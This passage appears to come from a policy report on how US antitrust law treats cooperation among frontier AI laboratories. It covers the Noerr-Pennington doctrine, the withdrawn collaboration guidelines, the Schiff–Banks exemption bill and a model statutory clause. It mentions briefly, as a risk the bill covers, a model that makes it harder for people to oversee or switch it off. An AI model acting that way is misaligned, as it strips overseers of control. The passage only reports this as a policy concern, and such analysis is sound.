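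The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so warnings about models that can attack power stations, and joint tests of such models, could qualify. A halt in training is possible in theory, because the Act does not limit these agreements to increasing production. But the attorney general would have to find that the halt served national defence and that no milder measure would work. The administration has dismissed the companies' request for an exemption, so political resistance is probably a bigger obstacle than the wording of the Act.

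### Petitions and orders

Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law that restricts competition, even if they expect to profit from it. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, when it protected a publicity campaign by railways for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. Lawyers call the rule the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, after that case and another from 1965. The three laboratories could therefore meet to agree on a bill that pauses all frontier training, draft it, and lobby for it together. They would need no approval, but the petition must be a genuine attempt to obtain the law and not just a way to burden a competitor with legal proceedings.

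The doctrine does not protect a joint halt intended to pressure Congress. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to pay, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within about two weeks. The lawyers could legally ask for higher fees together, but in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held their boycott illegal per se, even though they had won the increase through legislation.

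If Congress ordered a pause, the companies could safely obey. The government has already restricted particular models. Just Security reports that it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable for 18 days in 2026.

A voluntary government programme gives less protection. A 2026 executive order asked laboratories to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release, and each laboratory can agree to that independently. But suppose the three laboratories wanted to give the government 90 days and promised one another to wait, so that none would fall behind. That promise would be an agreement to delay products, and the executive order would not require it. Just Security warns that fear of antitrust law would probably prevent such a promise, even though the public might benefit.

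A state can also order companies to limit output. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that kept most of the state's raisin crop off the open market to support prices. Later cases added that the state must clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise the private companies that carry it out. California could perhaps protect a pause in AI training in this way, but not if it let the laboratories set their own limits on the pace of training without supervision.

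| Route | Who must approve | Protection | Information sharing | Joint tests | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Says whether the Department currently intends to sue; does not bind states or private plaintiffs | Yes | Yes | Approval very unlikely |
| FTC advisory opinion | FTC commissioners or staff | Some assurance about the FTC only | Yes | Yes | Approval very unlikely |
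| Research and Production Act | Nobody; partners notify both agencies | Rule of reason; actual damages only after notification | As part of a joint project | Yes | No |
| The same Act, for standards bodies | Nobody; the body notifies both agencies | The same, but only for the body | As needed for the standard | Common test methods | No |
| 2014 cyber statement | Nobody | Signals that the agencies are unlikely to object | Technical cyber threats | No | No |
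| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Nobody | Exempts covered sharing from antitrust law; due to expire on 11 December 2026 | Cyber threats | Only as help against a cyber threat | No |
| Defense Production Act | President or delegate, and attorney general | Defence against federal, state and private claims | Yes | Yes | Possible in theory |
| Joint petition | Nobody | Immunity for the petition | As needed for the petition | No | Only asking for one |
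| Conduct the law requires | Legislature or regulator with legal authority | Very strong for companies that only obey | If ordered | If ordered | If ordered |

### The guidelines the agencies withdrew

Much everyday cooperation has no special protection, so companies have to judge for themselves whether it is lawful. From 2000 to 2024 they could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, written by the Justice Department and the FTC. The guidelines started from the premise that "competitors sometimes need to collaborate", as quoted by Felstead. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they gave companies a framework for estimating whether the agencies would challenge a project and created "safety zones".

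One safety zone covered collaborations whose participants together had no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent groups had the resources and the incentive to do similar work. Neither covered agreements that are illegal per se, so a naked agreement to slow down would have fallen outside both.

The two tests could produce different results for frontier AI. If OpenAI and Anthropic held 45% of the market between them, they would fail the 20% test. But a joint project on detecting deception in models might pass the research test, because Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI could all do similar work. If all six members of the Frontier Model Forum joined the project, only laboratories outside the Forum would count toward the required three. SpaceXAI could be one, and the agencies would probably have to decide whether Chinese laboratories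 could be the other two.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* lists the four reasons the agencies gave: newer court decisions had overtaken the guidelines, the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes, the analytical methods were out of date, and the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI. The agencies published no replacement, so companies working on AI lost the general guidance without getting anything more specific.

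The safety zones were a promise about enforcement, not a legal rule, so the complaint about them is misplaced. ICLE argues that the zones gave no immunity and only told companies which projects the agencies were unlikely to challenge. The agencies do not need a statute to decide how to use their own staff. The age of the guidelines was a better reason to revise them, but they could have stayed in force while the agencies did so.

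On 23 February 2026 the agencies, now under the Trump administration, opened an inquiry into new guidance. Ferguson, who as a commissioner had dissented from the withdrawal, said his predecessors had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment". The FTC asked which topics, technologies and legal developments the guidance should cover. Its examples included algorithmic pricing, data sharing and joint licensing, but not AI safety.

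### What the comments asked for

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, ICLE, ITIF and Abbott, who wrote for the Mercatus Center, asked for safe harbours. The four organisations generally favour markets over regulation, but they disagreed about whether safe harbours should depend on market share.

| Group | Who they are | Market-share limit | Request most relevant to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Free-market advocacy group | None proposed | A safe harbour for AI safety and security work, and an updated cyber statement |
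| ICLE | Research centre on law and economics | 20% in general, 25% for research | Protection for sharing cyber threats at any market share |
| ITIF | Technology policy think tank | 20% in general; for research, at least three other independent efforts | The old safe harbour for information exchanges, as a starting point |
| Mercatus Center (Abbott) | Market-oriented centre at George Mason University | None proposed | A safe harbour for standards and safety tests with objective technical goals |

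ICLE borrowed its 25% limit for research from the EU, along with a two-year grace period for collaborations whose members grow. Without the grace period, a joint project could lose its protection because it had succeeded. Two developers with market shares of 12% and 11% would have a combined market share within the research limit but over the general one. If that share passed 25% in 2028, they would keep the protection until the end of 2030.

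These limits would help small developers more than the leading laboratories, whose combined market shares would probably exceed them. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, looks instead at what the companies do together, and regards market shares at one moment as poor guides in a fast-changing industry. He would protect common test methods, incident-reporting categories and secure ways of evaluating models, as long as companies did not use safety as a pretext for a cartel. His approach would be more useful to the three laboratories than a 20% limit because it covers the work they want to do.

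The Competitive Enterprise Institute comes closest to asking for what frontier laboratories need. It wants protection for work on ordinary failures, such as hallucinations, as well as on attacks. It also points out that the 2014 cyber statement mainly covers technical details such as internet addresses and the signatures of known attacks. The statement gives too little guidance on jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. The institute suggests that the agencies consult technical experts in government, which would help because antitrust lawyers are poorly placed to judge whether a jailbreak report contains more than a developer needs.

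ICLE's proposal on data sharing would fit a jailbreak exchange less well. It requires an independent administrator, data that is anonymised or combined and excludes business plans, and access for others on equal terms. But the Frontier Model Forum shares reports only with members, and a useful report may have to name the affected model. ICLE's separate protection for cyber threats has none of these conditions except a ban on sharing commercial information, but it covers only technical threats.

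None of the four proposals would protect the halt in training. Abbott expressly excludes naked agreements on output, and ICLE and ITIF would not extend their market-share protections to agreements that are illegal per se. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes Abbott's exclusions with approval.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also wants safe harbours. Its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) argues that uncertainty hurts startups most, because they cannot afford a legal review of every collaboration. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, urges the agencies to abandon safety zones and to drop the suggestion that enforcement may deter useful cooperation, according to *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ*. The agencies could partly satisfy both sides by publishing worked examples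 without a market-share limit. An engineer would learn more from an example about a jailbreak report than from a percentage.

The agencies had not published new guidelines or a draft by early December 2026. In July they were still revising the old ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The White House promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, but the agencies had issued no specific guidance on that either.

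New guidelines could make laboratories' lawyers more comfortable with warnings and tests, but could not change the Supreme Court's ruling on the engineers' ban on competitive bidding. One antitrust specialist in the Chamber of Commerce's November survey said that the ruling arguably prevents the agencies from excusing harm to competition because of a safety benefit. The same specialist still preferred guidance to a statute, because the agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily when the technology changes. But the agencies could also withdraw it after the next election, as they did the 2000 guidelines, even if laboratories had relied on it for a five-year testing programme.

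## Proposals to exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law

A federal statute could stop customers and state attorneys general from bringing antitrust suits, which agency guidance cannot do. In 2026 members of both parties in Congress proposed an antitrust exemption for companies that work together on AI security, and AI companies asked for one too.

"Safety cooperation" can mean sharing information about threats, testing models together, writing common standards, or limiting the pace of development. Most cooperation of the first three kinds is probably lawful already, but an agreement to slow development would need an exemption that covers it.

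People debating these exemptions often conflate narrow proposals with broad ones. In September Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". In October Law360 reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a joint slowdown. A good argument for the narrow waiver may not support the broad exemption.

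### What each proposal would protect

The Law Reform Institute wrote an early draft exemption in May 2025. Its main provision, which Felstead quotes, would have let companies exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or mitigate risks from frontier models. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a bill that also covers agreements to delay AI development. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already gives joint research some protection.

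Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government can authorise coordination on safety without waiting for Congress. The state would have to actively supervise the companies, as California did with its raisin growers.

| Proposal | Threat information | Joint testing | Common standards | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law Reform Institute draft | Exempt | Probably exempt, as "assistance" | Probably exempt for shared test methods | Not covered |
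| Schiff–Banks bill | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt for test methods; a promise to withhold models that fail needs notice | Exempt after notice |
| Felstead's amendment | Existing protection for joint projects | Existing protection | Existing protection for standards bodies | Rule of reason and single damages, but no immunity |
| New agency guidelines | Assurance from the agencies only | Same | Same | Very unlikely |
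| State authorisation | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible under active supervision |

### The Schiff–Banks bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distils or weaponises a model in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- A model substantially helps someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
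- A model disrupts critical infrastructure.
- A model makes it much harder for people to oversee it or switch it off.
- A model improves AI autonomously and creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above.
- Outsiders could gain unauthorised access to a model, either for one of those four countries or in a way that creates a substantial risk of the other harms.

A chatbot that invents legal cases would not count. Neither would an American start-up that distils a competitor's model to save money, unless it also created one of the listed dangers.

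The bill contains two exemptions. The first lets companies exchange information or assistance related to a covered risk. They must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security, which means that only an insubstantial part of what they do may serve another purpose. A company that receives information must have reasonable internal controls against using it for anything else. This exemption does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.

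The second exemption lets companies agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI. They must first send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice that describes the specific risk and the proposed restriction. They can act as soon as they file the notice, without waiting for a reply, and the restriction can last as long as they choose.

The list of banned subjects applies only to the first exemption. A ban on limiting output would defeat the purpose of the second exemption, but the sponsors could have kept the bans on fixing prices and dividing customers. An agreement on prices would almost certainly fail the exclusive-purpose test, but it is less clear that an agreement to divide customers would. For example, two laboratories might agree that one will offer its cybersecurity model only to banks and the other only to hospitals, and describe this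 as a limit on deployment.

The gap also affects distillation, which the sponsors mention most. If three laboratories jointly cut off a Chinese user suspected of distillation, a court might call that a boycott, which the first exemption does not cover. The laboratories could invoke the second exemption, because they would be limiting the use of their models, but would then have to file a notice before acting.

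A company that relies on either exemption must prove that it qualifies. Suppose two laboratories pause training because a model helped its testers design a pathogen, and the pause also saves each of them $5 billion. If a finance director welcomed the saving in an email, the laboratories might have to persuade a jury that money was not a substantial part of their reason for pausing, even though the email would not prove bad faith. The litigation could take two years even if they won.

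If the companies proved that their pause qualified for the exemption, private plaintiffs would lose, however much the pause had harmed customers. The attorney general could still seek an injunction by showing that the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. But the bill does not require anyone to weigh the danger against the harm to customers, so a two-year pause could qualify even if a two-month pause would have worked as well.

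### How a slowdown entered the bill

The proposed antitrust exemption began as protection for sharing information. Successive drafts extended it and reduced the government's power to stop agreements between the companies.

| Draft | Does it cover a slowdown? | When could the government seek to stop exempt conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Law Reform Institute, May 2025 | No | Whenever the conduct was anticompetitive and would have been illegal without the exemption |
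| House amendment, June 2026 | Exchanges of information or assistance to coordinate one, after notice to the attorney general and the FTC | If either found bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts |
| Senate amendment, 13 July 2026 | The same, after notice to the attorney general alone | If the attorney general found either |
| Schiff–Banks bill, 23 July 2026 | The agreement itself, after notice to the antitrust division | If the companies failed to prove their defence, or the attorney general showed an overall increase in risk |

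Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, proposed the June version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). A reasonable explanation for the change in the final column is that companies could lose the protection after an election if an attorney general could remove it merely by deciding that they had acted unreasonably. But the government could object to harm to competition under the earlier drafts, while under the latest one it can mainly object that the companies have made AI more dangerous.

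The sponsors' publicity barely mentions the slowdown. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, describes the permitted conduct as sharing threat information. It mentions "coordinated action" only in explaining that companies must give notice first. It also states that boycotts and market allocation remain illegal, but omits that this ban applies only to the first exemption.

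In the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the sponsors acknowledge more clearly that companies could delay or limit the deployment of "high-risk" models. The bill itself also covers development and training, and does not use the term "high-risk". In the same release, Banks calls AI a race that "America can't afford to lose", although the bill would let American companies agree to slow down.

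The listed supporters include Google, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the America First Policy Institute, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Whether the measure survives

The sponsors tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July contains the Schiff–Banks amendment, marked "ordered to lie on the table". This is the Senate's usual way of filing an amendment for possible later use, and does not mean senators rejected it. The fate of the whole Senate bill was uncertain that month, according to a news story posted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026).

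*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. This did not guarantee that the exemption would become law. In mid-November, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure on technology cooperation with Israel. By early December nobody had publicly reported that the AI exemption was in a final text.

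The separate bills had made little visible progress either. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) listed five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version, which went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors could reintroduce them but would have to start over.

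Two of the House co-sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also wrote the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft of a general AI law with a title on frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft, would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A laboratory would not need an antitrust exemption to submit to an audit required by law, but it would need one to agree with its rivals on a limit the law did not require, if that agreement would otherwise break antitrust law.

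### Felstead's options

Felstead considers legislation the cleanest and most durable solution, but sees congressional gridlock as a serious obstacle. He favours an exemption, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law, for sharing information about frontier risks, and finds "considerable merit" in the Law Reform Institute's draft.

He would amend the research act, which excludes most limits on output, to cover some pauses. Companies would have to show that a pause reduced a specific risk, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or an unexpected capability. They would also have to agree on the pause through a transparent process, limit its length and allow someone to review it. These conditions are considerably stricter than those in the Schiff–Banks bill.

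Amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to cover an agreement to pause AI development might still not protect the agreement, because the act does not make the agreements it covers lawful. Courts applying it consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", and after *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a lower risk of catastrophe is probably not one of them. Laboratories could therefore present evidence of danger and still lose, though they might owe only single damages instead of triple. To protect a pause, Congress would also have to tell judges to count the safety benefit.

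Felstead's other options need no legislation. The agencies could issue new collaboration guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, or at least promise to assess it under the rule of reason. They could also publish a shorter joint statement, as they did for cyber threats in 2014, or answer individual requests for business review letters. Felstead accepts that guidance has limits, but thinks it would usefully signal that enforcers want companies to cooperate on safety.

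### The case for an exemption

Supporters argue that legal uncertainty prevents useful cooperation. Schiff's office reports that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Suppose a distiller opens 300 accounts at each of three American laboratories and keeps every account just below the usage level that triggers a review. To each laboratory, these look like 300 ordinary customers. If the laboratories compared payment details, they might notice that the same cards had paid for all 900 accounts. But competitors should be careful about exchanging customer records, so a lawyer may tell them to wait.

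An exemption would let companies exchange warnings without asking permission each time, which matters because a criminal can start using a new jailbreak the same day, while companies are still waiting for approval. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that endorsed the bill, says companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent".

This is a good argument for the first exemption, though a limited one, because OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google without a waiver. The bill would also make companies prove good faith in court, so careful lawyers would still want to review unusual exchanges.

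The argument for a joint slowdown is that a laboratory that holds back alone loses customers and does little to protect the public. Just Security treats the race to release models and the spread of distilled models as parts of one collective-action problem, and recommends a firm legal basis for collaboration to address both.

But the two problems may need different remedies. Companies can fight distillation without giving customers less, whereas a slowdown works only by withholding or delaying something. Existing law also protects a slowdown much less, so the case for both new legislation and strict conditions is stronger there.

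An antitrust exemption would not protect a developer from liability for its products. If a model helped a criminal shut down a hospital, the hospital could still sue the developer for negligence, even if the developer had shared every warning it received. A law that limited such claims would raise the separate question of who should pay for accidents.

### Objections and replies

FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson complained that companies that want both regulation and antitrust exemptions may not be sincere, Law360 reported. The two requests are compatible, because a company may think that the government should set the limits and that the industry needs a temporary arrangement until it does. Ferguson's suspicion would still be justified if companies lobbied hard for an exemption and then quietly opposed the regulation. Congress could test their sincerity by offering an exemption that ends as soon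 as a federal rule takes effect.

**An exemption could entrench the leaders.** In October, the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging." A slowdown can let outsiders catch up, so whether it protects the leaders depends on what they agree to limit.

Suppose laboratory A's best model scores 100 on a measure of capability and laboratory B's scores 80. If they agree that neither will go above 120 this year, B can catch up. If they instead agree to improve by no more than 5 points a month, and both improve at that rate, after eight months A will be at 140 and B at 120, still 20 points behind. A limit on the rate of progress therefore protects the leader in a way that a common ceiling does not. But a laboratory that reaches a ceiling can no longer win customers with a more capable model.

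The leaders might also persuade cloud companies to refuse service to anyone outside the agreement. Congress could ban that without banning the slowdown.

Industries have used safety as a cover for limiting competition before, as with the engineers' ban on competitive bidding and the steel companies' campaign against plastic conduit. The best reply is that AI companies are asking Congress for an exemption, as the Supreme Court told the engineers to do. But Congress would still have to decide how to distinguish a sincere request from a pretext, and the Schiff–Banks bill largely leaves that to a later trial about the companies' motives.

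**Private companies should not decide public questions.** A year's delay might prevent a pandemic but also delay a cancer treatment. Executives have no special authority to choose between them, and most people affected do not vote for a company's board. Supporters of an exemption can reply that executives already make this choice whenever they release a model, and competition pushes them towards speed. That is true, but it supports giving the decision to a public official more than letting a group of executives make it together. The official could be slow, so companies may need the power to stop for a few weeks while the official considers the evidence.

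Hanley and Rao oppose the companies' request for an exemption but propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government provides "real leadership". Companies could use these talks to share warnings and arrange joint tests, which probably need no exemption anyway. But the talks could not make it lawful for companies to agree to slow down, and a laboratory that fears its rivals will go ahead may not stop because of talks alone.

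### What antitrust specialists told the Chamber of Commerce

The US Chamber of Commerce's November survey is the most direct evidence of what antitrust specialists think. It asked how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities, which is the fourth kind of cooperation. Respondents could answer that no exemption was needed because existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a naked restraint, or that "an exemption or guidance" was needed because such agreements carry obvious legal risk.

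Most respondents wanted guidance but no exemption. One preferred regulation in advance and opposed special treatment, arguing that major AI developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Another wrote "please, no exemption" and recommended business review letters, but had little confidence in today's agencies. At least one wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope".

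The results are hard to interpret. The second option combined two different remedies, so people who voted for it did not necessarily want an exemption. Several people who rejected an exemption also seem to have had ordinary safety cooperation in mind. One suggested a standards organisation, which could write a test for dangerous models but could not safely organise an industry-wide halt.

The Chamber quoted seven answers without naming anyone and did not publish how many people replied, so "most" could mean 6 out of 10 or 50 out of 60. The Chamber says its contributors come from across the political spectrum, but readers cannot check this or see who has worked for AI companies. The survey is decent evidence that experts dislike statutory exemptions, but weaker evidence about whether existing law could allow a truly necessary pause.

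### A model clause

A better statute could treat sharing and slowing down separately, as the following clause illustrates. Its subjects come from the Schiff–Banks bill and several of its limits come from Felstead.

1. **Covered subjects.** Companies may share information, run tests and write technical standards to prevent mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over a model, or theft of a model. They may agree to delay a defined class of models only if those models pose one of these dangers and no milder measure would work.
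2. **Banned subjects.** They may not discuss prices, divide customers, or coordinate wages or hiring. They may give training plans and release dates only to the government observer, who tells the others whether each company is complying.
3. **A government observer.** An official attends every meeting about a delay. A delay can start at once but ends after 30 days unless a designated public official finds in writing that the danger justifies its likely cost.
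4. **Records.** The companies keep minutes for ten years. The government publishes the participants' names, the dates and the general reason for a delay, but withholds details that would help an attacker.
5. **Open membership.** Any developer that meets published security conditions may join, and any member may leave. Members may not put pressure on outsiders.
6. **Expiry.** Each approved delay ends after 90 days unless the official makes a new finding. The whole exemption ends after four years, or earlier if a federal rule replaces it.
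7. **Loss of protection.** A company that discusses a banned subject or hides evidence loses its protection for the entire delay. The others keep theirs if they object and report it to the observer within ten days.

The ban on discussing wages matters because laboratories also compete for researchers. If three laboratories stopped training for three months, their executives might be tempted to agree not to recruit one another's idle staff, even though such an agreement would not make any model safer.

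| Feature | In the Schiff–Banks bill? | Objection it answers | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered subjects | Yes, but with no test of whether a delay is necessary | Safety can excuse anything | Experts may disagree about the danger |
| Banned subjects | Only for sharing information | A safety meeting can become a cartel | Companies can still signal their plans in public |
| Government observer | No; companies only send a notice | Private firms decide public questions | The observer may lack expertise or favour the industry |
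| Records | No duty to keep minutes; notices stay secret | Customers cannot see what companies agreed | Some evidence must stay secret |
| Open membership | No | Leaders shut out smaller firms | A larger group leaves customers with fewer alternatives |
| Expiry | No | Temporary measures become permanent | Congress may keep renewing it |
| Loss of protection | Partly; companies must prove good faith and an exclusive purpose | Companies can abuse the exemption without much risk | Plaintiffs still have to discover the abuse |

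Suppose laboratories A, B and C find on 1 March that their newest models can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. They file a notice, stop releasing such models and hand their test results to the observer. On 31 March the official approves the delay for another 90 days. In April an executive at A suggests that none of the three cut subscription prices during the delay. B agrees, but C objects and reports A and B the next day.

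A and B lose their protection, but C does not. If customers later prove that the delay cost them $200 million, A and B could owe $600 million in treble damages. That threat gives each company a reason to keep the meetings on topic, and gives C a reason to report its rivals even if it would have profited from higher prices. The rule could also lead a company to accuse a competitor falsely, so the observer's records would matter.

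Even with the clause, customers would wait longer for better models, and the official could misjudge the danger. An administration could refuse every delay because it wanted faster development, or approve delays too easily because it was close to the laboratories. Requiring approval also removes some of the legal certainty that supporters want, because a laboratory would not know at the start whether its agreement would last more than a month.

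Congress could pass only the parts on information, tests and standards, and leave out the parts on delays. Officials would then not have to weigh the risk of a pandemic against the loss of a product. The law would also address the complaint about distillation if it let companies act jointly against accounts they could show were fraudulent. People who think the race itself is the main danger would still need either a broader exemption or a law that sets the pace of development directly.

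Even a broad American exemption would not bind other countries. European authorities could still apply Article 101 to a slowdown that affected customers in the EU, and Chinese laboratories could keep training. A 30-day delay while officials examine a dangerous model might work despite both problems, but an agreement to slow the whole field for years would probably need other governments to take part.
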